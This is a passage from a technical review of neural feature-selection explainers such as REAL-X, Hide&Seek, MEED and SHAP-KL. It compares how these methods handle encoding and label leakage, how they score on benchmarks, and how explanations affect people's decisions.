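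Jethani and colleagues compared REAL-X with L2X, INVASE and a control called BASE-X on handwritten digits and chest X-rays. BASE-X uses REAL-X's optimisation method but trains the explainer and predictor together. About half of the X-rays showed an enlarged heart. For each method, they chose the smallest selections that kept the method's own predictor within five points of a model that used the whole image.

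| Method | Digits, own predictor | Digits, EVAL-X | X-rays, own predictor | X-rays, EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% | 74.3% | 52.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% | 74.3% | 51.7% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% | 75.0% | 70.3% |

On the X-rays, EVAL-X predicted little better than chance from any method's selections except REAL-X's. The results for BASE-X suggest that the improvement came from the random masks and not from the optimisation method. EVAL-X is biased towards REAL-X because it is trained in the same way as REAL-X's predictor. But two radiologists, who ranked the four methods' selections on 50 X-rays without a predictor, also preferred REAL-X. Its average rank was 1.08, and the next best was BASE-X at 2.29.

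Training on random masks can prepare the predictor poorly for very short explanations. A random mask of a 784-pixel image keeps about 392 pixels, so the predictor will almost never train on one that keeps only 20. This matters less when there are few features. For data with 11 features, Jethani and colleagues trained a separate model for each of the 2,048 possible masks, and EVAL-X scored only slightly lower than those models. An image has too many possible masks to repeat that check.

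### When the limit is too tight

REAL-X can still encode if it has to select fewer features than the explanation needs. Suppose it may select only one of the three inputs. A mask that always shows $x_1$ has an average loss of 0.81 bits, compared with 0.42 for the mask that follows the switch. The predictor can't infer the output from which input is selected, but the explainer still lowers the loss by using $x_3$ to pick the input whose value matches the output.

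Puli and colleagues found this in experiments. They limited REAL-X to one feature on an artificial switch problem, and on at least 80 percent of examples its selection matched the mask that omits the switch. They also built images from four patches, in which a colour determined whether the label came from the upper or lower animal photograph. REAL-X, limited to one patch, always chose the photograph that supplied the label and never the colour.

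EVAL-X has the same limitation when used as a test. Puli and colleagues proved that an explanation with the best possible EVAL-X score can't be encoding, but that score may be out of reach under a tight limit. Among explanations that fall short of it, an encoding one can score better than a non-encoding one. In the example, the encoding explanation scores 0.42 and the non-encoding one 0.81, where lower is better.

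They propose a stricter score, STRIPE-X, which subtracts a penalty for encoding from the EVAL-X score:

$$\text{STRIPE-X} = \text{EVAL-X} - \alpha\, I(E_v; y \mid x_v).$$

The last term is the information that the explainer's choice adds to the selected values, averaged over explanations. It is zero only when there is no encoding. Puli and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 20. In the three-input example, the mask that follows the switch has an EVAL-X score of −0.42 and an encoding term of 0.31 bits, so its STRIPE-X score is about −6.6. An explanation without encoding can't score below $-H(y)$, which is −1 here, so a lower score is a sign of encoding. Llama's explanations scored −2.78, below the threshold of −0.69 (both in natural logarithms).

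STRIPE-X needs trained networks to estimate both terms, and it multiplies errors in the encoding term by twenty. A bad estimate could therefore make an explanation fail even if its mask doesn't reveal the answer.

There is also evidence that EVAL-X can miss deliberate codes in text. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes selections built to convey a prediction through words that are statistically associated with each label. With ten words per film review, EVAL-X recovered the label 83.7 percent of the time, which was above the cutoff for detecting encoding, so the code went undetected. Training on random masks offers little protection because the words themselves point to the label. The selections are faulty because the words were chosen to match the prediction, whether or not they had led to it.

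### Replacing hidden features with random draws

REAL-X protects against encoding by separating the predictor's training from the explainer's. *Hide&Seek* trains them together but changes what the predictor receives. It replaces hidden values with values drawn at random from the same feature in other inputs, so there are no zeros to mark the hidden positions. Its mask values $m_j$ lie between 0 and 1, and the predictor receives the blend

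$$z_j = m_j x_j + (1 - m_j)\hat{x}_j,$$

where $\hat{x}_j$ is the random draw. Gradients can pass through this formula directly, so the method doesn't need Gumbel-softmax or trial and error. A feature counts as selected if its mask value is above 0.5.

In the three-input example, the predictor now receives three numbers, each +1 or −1, with nothing to indicate which is real. If the mask follows the switch, one of the first two numbers always equals the output. The predictor is always right when those two agree but only half the time when they differ, so its accuracy falls from 100 to 75 percent. Showing $x_3$ as well restores it to 100 percent.

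*Hide&Seek* argues that leakage is impossible if the mask is all-or-nothing and the replacements follow the right distribution given the selected values. The example meets both conditions because the inputs are independent. The predictor can't detect the hidden positions, but a mask that follows the switch still provides 0.5 bits about the output, compared with 0.19 for a mask that always shows $x_1$. An explainer strictly limited to one feature would therefore still benefit from encoding. *Hide&Seek* has no such limit and instead penalizes mask values. In its main tests, the penalty was only about 0.04 bits per feature, much less than the benefit of including a switch.

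### How often each method finds the switch

The main tests of *Hide&Seek* use six artificial datasets with 11 independent features. In Syn1, the label is 1 with probability $1/(1+e^{x_1x_2})$, so only the first two features matter. Syn2 uses features 3 to 6, and Syn3 uses features 7 to 10. In the other three datasets, the sign of feature 11 determines which of two formulas applies. Syn4 switches between the formulas of Syn1 and Syn2, Syn5 between those of Syn1 and Syn3, and Syn6 between those of Syn2 and Syn3. The methods learn directly from the labels, with no black box.

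Feature 11 always matters in Syn4 to Syn6. INVASE selected it for about 51 percent of inputs and L2X for about 58 percent, while REAL-X and Hide&Seek both had a median of 100 percent. In *Hide&Seek*'s explanation of INVASE's result, the predictor can treat a 0 in place of feature 11 as a code for, say, "positive", so the explainer only has to show the feature when it is negative, which is half the time.

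In a variant of the test where the features had a slight correlation of 0.1, INVASE selected the switch for only 6 percent of inputs, far below half, averaged over one run on each dataset. In this kind of problem, the other selected features can reveal which formula applies, so an explainer may never need to select the switch.

For each method, the table gives the percentage of important features that it found (true discoveries) and the percentage of its selected features that were unimportant (false discoveries). Each figure is the median of 20 runs.

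| Dataset | Hide&Seek | REAL-X | INVASE | L2X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syn1 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 9 | 100 / 0 | 30 / 70 |
| Syn2 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 4 | 100 / 0 | 75 / 25 |
| Syn3 | 99 / 0 | 82 / 1 | 91 / 0 | 43 / 57 |
| Syn4 | 99 / 4 | 98 / 15 | 90 / 4 | 44 / 65 |
| Syn5 | 97 / 3 | 88 / 9 | 83 / 1 | 53 / 57 |
| Syn6 | 98 / 4 | 91 / 4 | 90 / 9 | 53 / 47 |

INVASE falls short on the last three datasets almost entirely because of failures to select the switch, feature 11. Adding that feature to its selections would raise its true discoveries to at least 99.8 percent on all three.

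L2X's figures are harder to interpret because it did no better than chance on Syn4. It had to select five of the 11 features, and choosing five at random would find about 45 percent of the important ones, with about 64 percent false discoveries. Its 58 percent rate for the switch may therefore reflect poor training more than encoding. With a million training examples instead of 10,000, its true discoveries on Syn4 rose to 83 percent. Jethani and colleagues got 79 to 81 percent true discoveries from L2X on the same three switch problems with 10,000 examples, but it still selected the switch for only 24 to 62 percent of inputs.

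Hide&Seek was also fast. It took 5 seconds to train and to explain 10,000 inputs, compared with 3 seconds for L2X, 76 seconds for REAL-X and 79 minutes for INVASE. Much of this gap could come from differences in set-up. Hide&Seek's networks had about 3,000 parameters, while REAL-X's had 57,000 and INVASE's 100,000. INVASE also trained for 10,000 epochs, compared with 500 for Hide&Seek.

Hide&Seek's accuracy depends not only on the random draws but also on how its penalty for selected features grows during training. The penalty starts near zero and grows with the square of the training time, so the predictor can learn before the explainer starts dropping features. When the penalty grew linearly instead, average true discoveries fell from 98 to 78 percent.

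### Correlated features and larger inputs

Random draws can produce combinations that never occur in real data, such as an applicant whose dollar and euro incomes disagree. A predictor could learn to spot these combinations and infer which features the mask had hidden. *Hide&Seek* tested for this by giving every pair of features the same correlation, which it varied from 0 to 0.9. The method still selected the switch for at least 99.4 percent of inputs.

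Selecting the important features was harder with real data. The researchers took records of credit card customers, whose monthly bills and payments are highly correlated, and generated labels from the same six formulas, using age as the switch in the three that have one. On those three problems, Hide&Seek found 87 to 96 percent of the important features, but 28 to 39 percent of its selections were false discoveries. It still had the best F1 score, which balances the two kinds of error, on all three. On Syn2, which has no switch, it found only 67 percent of the important features, while INVASE found all of them with no false discoveries.

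Adding 89 irrelevant features to the original 11 also narrowed its lead. The table gives the F1 scores, out of 100, on the switch problems.

| Dataset | Hide&Seek | REAL-X | INVASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syn4 | 66 | 68 | 53 |
| Syn5 | 77 | 68 | 63 |
| Syn6 | 70 | 68 | 84 |

INVASE did best on Syn6 even though nothing in its training prevents encoding. With 100 features, separating the relevant ones from the noise can matter more than finding one switch feature. Averaging the masks of ten Hide&Seek models, each trained on a random 90 percent of the features, raised Hide&Seek's scores to 73, 79 and 75.

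## Does an explainer that knows the prediction overstate it?

An explanation can mislead even if the mask contains no code. Suppose a black box scores a review by adding up each word's contribution to the log-odds of "positive" ($\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ for a probability $p$). "Superb" and "charming" each add 1, "tedious" subtracts 1 and "clumsy" subtracts 0.9. The total is 0.1, so the black box gives "positive" a probability of 52.5 percent. The table shows what happens if an explainer may select two words and the hidden words contribute nothing.

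| Words shown | Total | Probability of "positive" | KL divergence from the full prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.1 | 52.5% | 0 |
| "Superb", "charming" | 2.0 | 88.1% | 0.56 bits |
| "Superb", "clumsy" | 0.1 | 52.5% | 0 |
| "Superb", "tedious" | 0.0 | 50.0% | 0.002 bits |
| "Tedious", "clumsy" | −1.9 | 13.0% | 0.64 bits |

When a review mixes praise and criticism, an explainer that looks for support for "positive" will show the praise and make a close prediction look confident. *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) calls this label leakage, which occurs when an explanation built for a class makes that class look more likely than the full input does. Label leakage works through the visible words, so it also affects a predictor trained on random masks. It differs from encoding, which conveys the answer through which features the mask keeps.

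### Explanations for one class or for all of them

Jethani and colleagues call a method class-dependent if its scores for an input $x$ change with the class being explained, so that $e(x,c) \neq e(x,c')$ for some classes $c$ and $c'$. LIME, SHAP, Grad-CAM and FastSHAP are class-dependent. A class-independent method, $e(x)$, gives each input a single list of scores. Such a method is also distribution-aware if the features it scores highest keep the probabilities of all the classes close to those for the full input. In the example, its highest scores should go to "superb" and "clumsy" rather than to the two words of praise.

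They prove three lemmas about these methods. Let $y$ be the true label, $x_S$ the selected features and $p$ the true probabilities. The first lemma says that when a class-dependent method receives the true label, the selected features can predict that label better than the full input does:

$$\mathbb{E}[\log p(y\mid x_S)] > \mathbb{E}[\log p(y\mid x)].$$

Suppose the black box is well calibrated, so 52.5 percent of reviews with these four words are positive. An explainer with the true labels can show the praise when the review is positive and the criticism when it is negative. The average cross-entropy is 1.00 bits with all four words but 0.19 bits with the selected two. Two words can't contain more information about the label than the whole review, so the improvement has to come from the explainer's access to the label.

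The second lemma says that this can't happen with a class-independent method:

$$\mathbb{E}[\log p(y\mid x_S)] \leq \mathbb{E}[\log p(y\mid x)].$$

The explainer computes its selection from the input, so the selection can't add information about the label. In the example, it has to make the same selection for positive and negative reviews that contain the same four words. If it always shows the praise, the cross-entropy rises to 1.55 bits, because 47.5 percent of those reviews are negative but the probability of "negative" given the praise alone is only 12 percent.

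This lemma also covers an explainer that receives the black box's predicted class, $\hat{y}$, since the input determines the prediction. However, the guarantee is only an average. The third lemma says that for some individual inputs, a method using the predicted class can still overstate it:

$$p(\hat{y}\mid x_S) > p(\hat{y}\mid x).$$

Jethani and colleagues prove this with a model that has two binary inputs and always predicts the same class, with a probability of 100 percent if $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$, and 50 percent otherwise. The explainer shows $x_1$ when it is 1 and shows $x_2$ when $x_1$ is 0. With the input frequencies they chose, $x_1 = 1$ on its own implies a probability of 75 percent, and $x_2 = 0$ on its own implies 90 percent. The explanation therefore overstates the prediction for 50 percent of inputs and understates it for 40 percent.

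Giving the explainer the predicted class adds no information in this example, because the class never changes. An explainer can overstate a prediction without receiving it as input.

### The label, the top class or the probabilities

An explainer that receives true labels as input can inflate its test scores, so Jethani and colleagues advise against supplying them. INVASE and CXPlain use labels only in training and explain a new input without its label, so the second lemma applies to them.

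The predicted class is safer, but it leaves out how confident the black box was. The explainer receives "positive" whether the probability is 52.5 or 99.9 percent, and has to infer the difference from the text. MEED's explainer receives the full output instead, here 0.525 and 0.475, and Liang and colleagues don't assume that true labels are available at any stage. The full output at least indicates that the review was a close call. (For a deterministic black box, the explainer could in principle work this out from the text.)

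*Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand, 2024) uses a stricter definition. It forbids what Puli and colleagues call encoding, which it calls "label leakage", and also forbids selections that reveal the values of hidden features. To meet both conditions, the probability of a selection may depend only on the feature values it shows. The black box's output usually depends on hidden features too, so an explainer that uses the output will generally break this rule, as will most explainers that read the whole input.

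Their own method, SUWR, reveals features in steps and bases each choice only on what it has already revealed. It might still reveal "superb", then "charming", and stop, but it would be just as likely to do so whatever the other words were. So if those two words imply an 88 percent chance that a review is positive, about 88 percent of the reviews explained this way would be positive. A single review may still look more positive than it is, but the errors cancel out across reviews.

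### What the training rewards

The explainer's objective matters as much as its input. Jethani and colleagues' FastSHAP network receives only the black-box model's input, not a class. It outputs a separate list of scores for every class, and the user picks a list. The explanations still depend on the class because the training objective evaluated each class's list separately.

Dabkowski and Gal's loss for image masks includes $-\log f_c(X_M)$, which falls as the selected region makes class $c$ more likely. Applied to the review, this term would be 0.93 bits for a selection that preserves the 52.5 percent prediction and 0.18 bits for the praise. Pan and colleagues' reward, the probability divided by the number of features kept, would be 0.26 for the first selection and 0.44 for the praise, so both objectives reward overstatement.

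Cross-entropy against the black box's full output penalizes overstatement. The loss is lowest when the predictor gives "positive" 52.5 percent, as the black box does, and higher for both 88 and 13 percent. *Hide&Seek* states the goal as $p(y\mid x_S) = p(y\mid x)$. This penalty requires the targets to be probabilities. If a developer rounds 52.5 percent to "positive" before training, the loss again favours the praise.

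MEED's predictor trains this way, so its part of the loss discourages overstatement, but the adversary's part can reward it. In the main formula, the explainer minimises the predictor's loss minus the adversary's. If both networks treat hidden words as contributing nothing, the praise scores 1.55 − 1.64 = −0.09 bits, while "superb" and "clumsy" score about zero. Lower is better, so the explainer would choose the praise. The adversary's loss is higher there because the leftover criticism makes it confident about a nearly even prediction.

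On IMDB reviews, however, MEED's explainer pushes the adversary towards the wrong label. In this example, that means reversing the probabilities, so the target for "positive" is 47.5 percent. The two losses then total 3.06 bits for the praise and 2.00 bits for the balanced pair, so the explainer would select the balanced pair. A small change in the adversary's target can therefore determine whether the explanation is one-sided.

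The fidelity results can't show which kind of explanation MEED produced. Liang and colleagues converted each output to its top class before measuring agreement, so probabilities of 52.5 and 88 percent would both count as "positive". MEED's high score on IMDB could therefore reflect accurate probabilities or badly inflated ones. Comparing the black box's probabilities before and after masking would help distinguish the two cases.

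### Scoring features by the whole distribution

SHAP-KL, one of two methods that Jethani and colleagues introduce in *Don't be fooled*, replaces the payoff in SHAP. Ordinary SHAP values a set of features by the probability of one class. SHAP-KL values it by how well it preserves the probabilities of all the classes:

$$v_x(S) = -D\bigl(p(Y\mid x)\,\|\,p(Y\mid x_S)\bigr).$$

The highest possible value is zero, for a perfect match. SHAP-KL estimates the probabilities with a surrogate, as FastSHAP does, and samples subsets to calculate the scores, as Kernel SHAP does. FastSHAP-KL trains a network to output the same scores in one pass, with one list per input instead of one per class.

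Neither method guarantees a balanced selection. In the four-word example, the exact SHAP-KL scores are 0.020 bits each for "superb" and "charming", −0.018 for "clumsy" and −0.020 for "tedious". The two words of praise score highest, and selecting them turns the 52.5 percent prediction into 88 percent. "Clumsy" is useful next to "superb" but harmful next to "tedious", and a Shapley value averages over both cases. Comparing whole pairs would have found the balanced selection.

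Jethani and colleagues acknowledge that SHAP-KL and FastSHAP-KL don't directly optimise the set of top-scoring features, and that a single ranking can't always contain the best set of every size. For example, if one feature is the best choice alone but two others are the best pair, no ranking gives both.

### Heart tracings, retinas and hospital notes

Jethani and colleagues compared seven class-dependent methods with three distribution-aware ones on medical data. One classifier detected right bundle branch block, a conduction fault, in electrocardiograms. Another graded diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, and the third used hospital discharge notes to predict whether a patient would return within 30 days.

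For each method, they took a predictor trained on randomly masked inputs and gave it only the highest-scoring features, starting with none and adding more until it had the full input. They averaged the log probability it gave the true label. When they explained the true class, many of the class-dependent methods had a higher average with some of the features than with all of them, on all three datasets.

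SHAP-KL and FastSHAP-KL generally did not exceed the full-input score. The two exceptions, both slight, were SHAP-KL on the notes and FastSHAP-KL on the retinas. The second lemma rules out leakage in these cases, so the excess must come from errors in the predictor or chance variation in the test data. The class-dependent methods had a larger excess, so most of theirs was probably leakage.

The table shows the scores when the class-dependent methods explained the predicted class instead. Scores closer to zero are better. SHAP-S is SHAP with the same surrogate as SHAP-KL, so the two differ only in the payoff. Integrated Gradients averages the model's gradients between a blank input and the real one.

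| Method | Class-dependent | Electrocardiograms | Retinas | Notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP-KL | No | −0.073 | −1.596 | −0.618 |
| SHAP-S | Yes | −0.095 | −1.623 | −0.614 |
| FastSHAP-KL | No | −0.075 | −1.400 | −0.634 |
| FastSHAP | Yes | −0.088 | −1.851 | −0.627 |
| REAL-X | No | −0.068 | −1.879 | Training failed |
| Grad-CAM | Yes | −0.069 | −1.988 | Not applicable |
| Integrated Gradients | Yes | −0.128 | −1.443 | −0.635 |
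| LIME | Yes | −0.095 | −1.594 | −0.614 |

On electrocardiograms, the distribution-aware methods did well, but Grad-CAM nearly matched the best of them. On retinas, FastSHAP-KL clearly beat FastSHAP. But the retina scores were poor overall. The test set had equal numbers of five disease grades, so giving each grade a probability of 20 percent without looking at the photograph would score −1.61, better than four of the eight methods in the table. The scores may be poor partly because 73.5 percent of the eyes in the training data were healthy.

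On the notes, the class-dependent methods were slightly ahead, although the confidence intervals for SHAP-KL and SHAP-S overlap. Readmission was hard to predict. Given one patient who was readmitted and one who wasn't, the classifier ranked the readmitted patient as higher risk only 77.5 percent of the time. Many of its predictions may have been close calls, and the four-word example shows that SHAP-KL's ranking can go wrong in such cases.

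Jethani and colleagues prove that, without access to true labels, a distribution-aware method gets the best possible score, so the test favours such methods in principle. This makes the class-dependent methods' results on the notes more striking, but it also means the test can't show whether people should want a balanced explanation.

### When one-sided evidence is a fair answer

Someone who asks "why positive?" may only want to know what counted in favour of "positive", and the praise answers that well. Jethani and colleagues accept this when the class is the same for every input. Their example is a chemist with a model that predicts which molecules stop a bacterium from growing. The chemist wants to know which parts of a molecule raise the predicted probability in order to design a better one. One-sided evidence is also enough for a developer looking for silly reasons, such as the word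 "Posting" in a message header.

The same evidence misleads someone who is deciding whether to believe the prediction, or who reads the highlights instead of the full input. Jethani and colleagues imagine a doctor starting a shift with time to read only the highlighted parts of a patient's notes. The model predicts a 52 percent risk of death, but highlights chosen for that prediction could leave out the reassuring findings. Even one missing word can matter, since "denies chest pain" means the opposite without "denies".

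The overstatement comes from keeping only the highest scores, so showing every score with its sign avoids it. For example, the contributions 1, 1, −1 and −0.9 to the class "positive" together give a prediction of 52.5 percent. Grad-CAM also sets negative values to zero, so its maps can't show evidence against a class. When a text has hundreds of words, a reader might instead compare the top words for each class, but Jethani and colleagues doubt that people can realistically combine several explanations in their heads.

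Experiments with people suggest that showing both sides reduces some errors but doesn't always improve overall accuracy. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) asked three groups of 50 people to judge 50 beer reviews with help from a classifier. All three groups saw the classifier's prediction and confidence. One group also saw highlighted words for the predicted class, and another saw them for both classes. Highlights made people more likely to follow wrong predictions, even though they could see the classifier's confidence. This effect was weaker when both classes were highlighted, but overall accuracy was higher when only the predicted class was. Neither kind of highlighting significantly improved accuracy over showing the prediction and confidence alone.

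*Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) reported a more favourable result for balanced evidence. Participants judged whether a house's price was low, medium or high, using numbers that measured how much each feature changed the log-odds of a price range. People who saw this evidence for all three ranges, but not the model's prediction, made better decisions than people who saw evidence only for the predicted range, with or without the prediction. Compared with the group that saw the prediction, they agreed with the model less often when it was wrong, but also slightly less often when it was right.

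Weighing both sides takes more effort, as *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) notes, so it suits a doctor with time to consider a diagnosis better than someone checking thousands of routine decisions. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) argues for presenting evidence for and against each option, but accepts that a recommendation with reasons may work best for decisions at scale. One-sided support might also help people who trust a model too little, and *Adjust for Trust* (2025) proposes showing it only to them.

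Explanations that support a prediction don't always mislead people. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people followed wrong advice no more often when it came with a written explanation quoting the relevant evidence than when it came with no explanation. The paper suggests that people could spot inconsistencies in the evidence, but warns that cherry-picked evidence could still be highly persuasive.

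## Does seeing the output lead to better feature selection?

Liang and colleagues tested MEED on five tasks with two classes each. For every task they trained a black box, then trained explainers to select a fixed number of features from each input.

| Dataset | Classes | Features selected | Black box's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Positive and negative reviews | 10 words | 88.60% |
| MNIST | Handwritten 3s and 8s | 25 of 784 pixels | 99.89% |
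| Fashion-MNIST | Pullovers and coats (or shirts; the paper gives both) | 64 of 784 pixels | 92.20% |
| ImageNet | Gorillas and zebras | 10% of pixels | 100% |
| *Honor of Kings* | Teenagers and adults | 10% of measurements | 90.16% |

They measured fidelity with the same four scores they used to test MEED's adversary. The black box and a new predictor each made predictions from the selected features alone, then from the unselected ones alone. The scores should be high for selected features and low for unselected ones.

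An explanation can score well on whether its selected words reproduce the label and badly on whether removing them changes it. If a review contains thirty words of praise, any ten are enough to reproduce the label "positive", but removing those ten doesn't change the label because twenty remain.

### Where MEED wins and where it loses

The table shows how often the black box kept its label, with the rate for the selected features before the slash and the rate for the unselected features after it. INFD, Yeh and colleagues' method, perturbs an input many times and fits scores that predict the change in output.

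| Method | IMDB | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEED | 98.48 / 59.05 | 99.04 / 74.70 | 97.80 / 66.65 | 83 / 98 |
| VIBI | 90.79 / 80.36 | 98.29 / 86.29 | 84.10 / 70.85 | 78 / 98 |
| L2X | 89.23 / 82.90 | 91.38 / 91.18 | 77.30 / 87.30 | 78 / 99 |
| CXPlain | 90.60 / 80.01 | 99.40 / 64.77 | 59.65 / 16.50 | 77 / 96 |
| Gradient × Input | 87.31 / 86.25 | 99.45 / 67.64 | 62.15 / 66.25 | 56 / 95 |
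| LIME | 89.75 / 82.13 | 80.37 / 99.75 | 75.63 / 94.30 | 77 / 98 |
| INFD | 40.50 / 99.80 | 89.62 / 96.62 | 100 / 45.80 | Too slow |

MEED has a large lead on IMDB, but on MNIST, CXPlain and Gradient × Input beat it on both scores. Liang and colleagues point out that CXPlain learns from the true labels and that its importance scores change much more after slight changes to an image.

On Fashion-MNIST, the 64 pixels INFD selected preserved the label on every image. Liang and colleagues attribute this to the garments' similar position in every picture. INFD takes half a second per image, compared with 0.0001 seconds for MEED, and would take over an hour for one ImageNet photograph.

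On Fashion-MNIST, removing the pixels CXPlain selected changed the black box's label on 83.5 percent of images, far more than for any other method. But those pixels alone preserved the label on fewer than 60 percent of images, which is close to the worst result. Whichever method selected the pixels, a new predictor could still recover the label from the remaining ones at least 94 percent of the time. The garment was still recognisable, and the black box was probably reacting to the holes left by the removed pixels.

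Liang and colleagues tested no other explainer on the *Honor of Kings* data, so MEED's 95.68 percent there has nothing to stand against.

In the MEED study, people also guessed the black box's label from the selected features. Twenty employees of Tencent, where four of the five authors worked, did this for 500 reviews. Their guesses matched the black box's label 92.98 percent of the time with MEED's words, 84.97 percent with CXPlain's and 84.33 percent with VIBI's. Fifteen employees with machine-learning expertise did the same for 500 digits. The paper says MEED significantly outperformed the other methods here too, but in its results MEED scored 94.46 percent, just below CXPlain (94.57) and Gradient × Input (94.58).

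### What changed without the output

L2X and VIBI lack both MEED's adversary and its output feedback, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of the output feedback. To test that effect, Liang and colleagues trained a version of MEED on IMDB and gave its explainer only the text.

| Words shown | Network | With output | Without output | Better version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | Black box | 98.48% | 92.47% | With output |
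| Selected | New predictor | 98.70% | 91.99% | With output |
| Unselected | Black box | 59.05% | 54.28% | Without output |
| Unselected | New predictor | 81.83% | 79.82% | Without output |

The six-point gain in the top row amounts to about 750 of the 12,500 test reviews. Liang and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence for output feedback, but only the scores for selected words support them. When they removed the selected words, the black box changed its label on 45.7 percent of reviews without output feedback and 41.0 percent with it. The explainer that never received the output was slightly better at finding words the black box needed. (The figures are averages over 20 runs with no measure of spread, so the two-point difference in the last row may be chance.)

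Even the six-point gain is hard to interpret, because output feedback could raise fidelity by several points without making the explainer any better at identifying the words the black box relied on. For example, an explainer that has learned nothing about the black box could pick ten words from a list of positive words or a list of negative ones, whichever matches the output. If the black box responds to sentiment words at all, it will nearly always repeat its label when given those ten words. Without the output, the same explainer has to predict the label from the text, and if it is right 92 percent of the time, it will score about 92 percent.

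Some of the gain in fidelity may well come from better feature selection, because seeing the output should help the explainer with reviews that the black box misclassified. But on the Bollywood review, which the black box wrongly classified as positive, fidelity rises by the same amount whether the explainer uses the output to select the words that caused the error or just to select any positive words. Fidelity therefore can't distinguish better selection from label leakage.

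A search that uses the predicted class can push this kind of score very high. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) tried random search, which runs the classifier on random selections of words and keeps the one that makes it most confident in its original prediction. Each method could run the classifier about 1,000 times. On SNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, LIME's selections lowered the classifier's confidence by 20.0 points on average, while those from random search raised it by 1.5 points. On questions about medical trials, a more systematic search found selections that made the classifier 20.8 points more confident than the full text did. Hase and colleagues also tried a trained explainer similar to VIBI, but dropped it early because it did far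 worse than the other scoring methods.

### Models with known relevant words

To test whether an explainer picks the right words, researchers need a model whose relevant words they already know. *Can I Trust the Explainer?* (Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2019) uses a network that rates beers from written reviews. One part of the network selects words from the review, and another computes the rating from those words alone.

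An unselected word could still affect the rating by changing which words the network selects, which is a form of encoding. Camburu and colleagues therefore ran the selected words through the network again and kept only the reviews for which it selected exactly the same words. For ratings of aroma, this excluded 72 percent of the reviews. In the rest, they treated the unselected words as having no influence, although the check could miss two words whose effects cancel out, because it removes all the unselected words together. They then counted a selected word as clearly mattering if removing it changed the rating by at least 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

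An explainer makes a definite mistake if it ranks a word with no influence above a word that clearly mattered. The table shows the percentage of reviews with such mistakes.

| Mistake | Rating | LIME | SHAP | L2X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked word had no influence | Appearance | 4.24 | 4.74 | 6.58 |
| | Aroma | 14.79 | 4.24 | 12.95 |
| | Palate | 2.92 | 2.65 | 12.77 |
| At least one word in the wrong order | Appearance | 24.39 | 16.81 | 28.85 |
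| | Aroma | 32.08 | 13.53 | 31.61 |
| | Palate | 13.93 | 9.20 | 29.83 |

L2X did worse than SHAP throughout, even though it was designed to select features. Camburu and colleagues suspect this is because L2X selects a fixed number of words. They set that number to between 13 and 23, based on how many words people had highlighted, but usually only one or two words clearly mattered.

In one review, the only word that clearly mattered to the palate rating was "gorgeous". L2X left it out of its top 13 and put "taste", "great", "mouthfeel" and "lacing" first. People who assumed the network worked sensibly might have approved of that choice. MEED's human test has the same weakness, since anyone can guess "negative" from ten negative words, even if the black box ignored some of them.

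Camburu and colleagues' test counts only mistakes that they can be sure of, so an explainer that passes could still be wrong. Even so, it would be a better test of output feedback than fidelity is. Liang and colleagues did not run it, but someone could train MEED on these networks with and without the output. If the output helps the explainer find the words that the network used, the error rates should fall. If it mainly helps the explainer find words that agree with the rating, fidelity should rise while the error rates stay the same.

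For images, *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) uses a classifier trained to output a chosen class whenever a small trigger appears, so the trigger's pixels are known to be the relevant ones. The benchmark then replaces the pixels that an explainer marked with pixels from the same picture without the trigger. Because the replacements are real image content, the shape of the mask carries little information about the class. However, a trigger is an unusually simple cue, and an explainer that finds it may still fail on a classifier that relies on many small cues.

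### Benchmarks of neural feature selection

Most feature-selection benchmarks test methods that choose one set of features for a whole dataset. Output feedback doesn't apply to these methods, because they use the same features for every input. The benchmarks still show how easily neural networks select irrelevant features.

Passemiers, Folco and colleagues (2024), in *A quantitative benchmark of neural network feature selection methods*, hid a few relevant features among up to 2,048, with 1,000 examples. In one dataset, the positive examples formed a ring when plotted by two of the features. Random forests ranked those two features highest at every dataset size tested. On average across sizes, LassoNet, one of the better neural methods, found 35 percent of them, and FSNet, another neural method, found 20 percent. LassoNet did best on XOR, where it found an average of 82 percent of the relevant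 features, compared with 55 percent for random forests.

Overfitting was a large part of the problem. 64 features of pure noise were enough for an ordinary neural network to fit all 1,000 labels. Explainers for black-box models are less prone to overfitting, because a developer can keep collecting inputs and label any of them by running the model.

On real data, nobody knows which features are relevant. *SelectArena* (Schäfer, Matus and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds columns of random noise and measures what share of the selected features come from the original data. It compares 15 established methods, none of them neural, on 71 datasets. The F-test, a classical statistic, gave the best compromise between accuracy, speed, stability and rejection of noise, although it scores each column on its own and so would miss an XOR pair. A developer could also test an explainer this way, by adding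 noise columns that the black box never receives. An explainer that selects one of them is certainly wrong.

The features that reproduce a model's output are not always the ones that predict the truth, so an explainer with high fidelity may not have found the features most useful for the task. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a linear model to imitate a neural network that predicted medical insurance costs. It captured 92 percent of the variation in the network's output but only 67 percent of the variation in actual costs. A linear model trained directly on the costs captured 78 percent of their variation.

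### Disputes over masking and retraining

Both of Liang and colleagues' judges have critics. The objection to the black box is that it never learned what a blank means. Hase and colleagues argue that its reaction to masked text depends partly on accidents such as its random starting weights, which nobody expects an explanation to reflect. They propose training the classifier on both randomly masked and complete inputs. This lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points on average but changed the explanation scores a great deal. On a set of yes-or-no questions, removing the words chosen by random search lowered an ordinary classifier's confidence by 55.8 points, compared with 31.6 for a classifier trained on masked inputs. A bank could use this method when training its own model, but it isn't available to an auditor who can only query that model.

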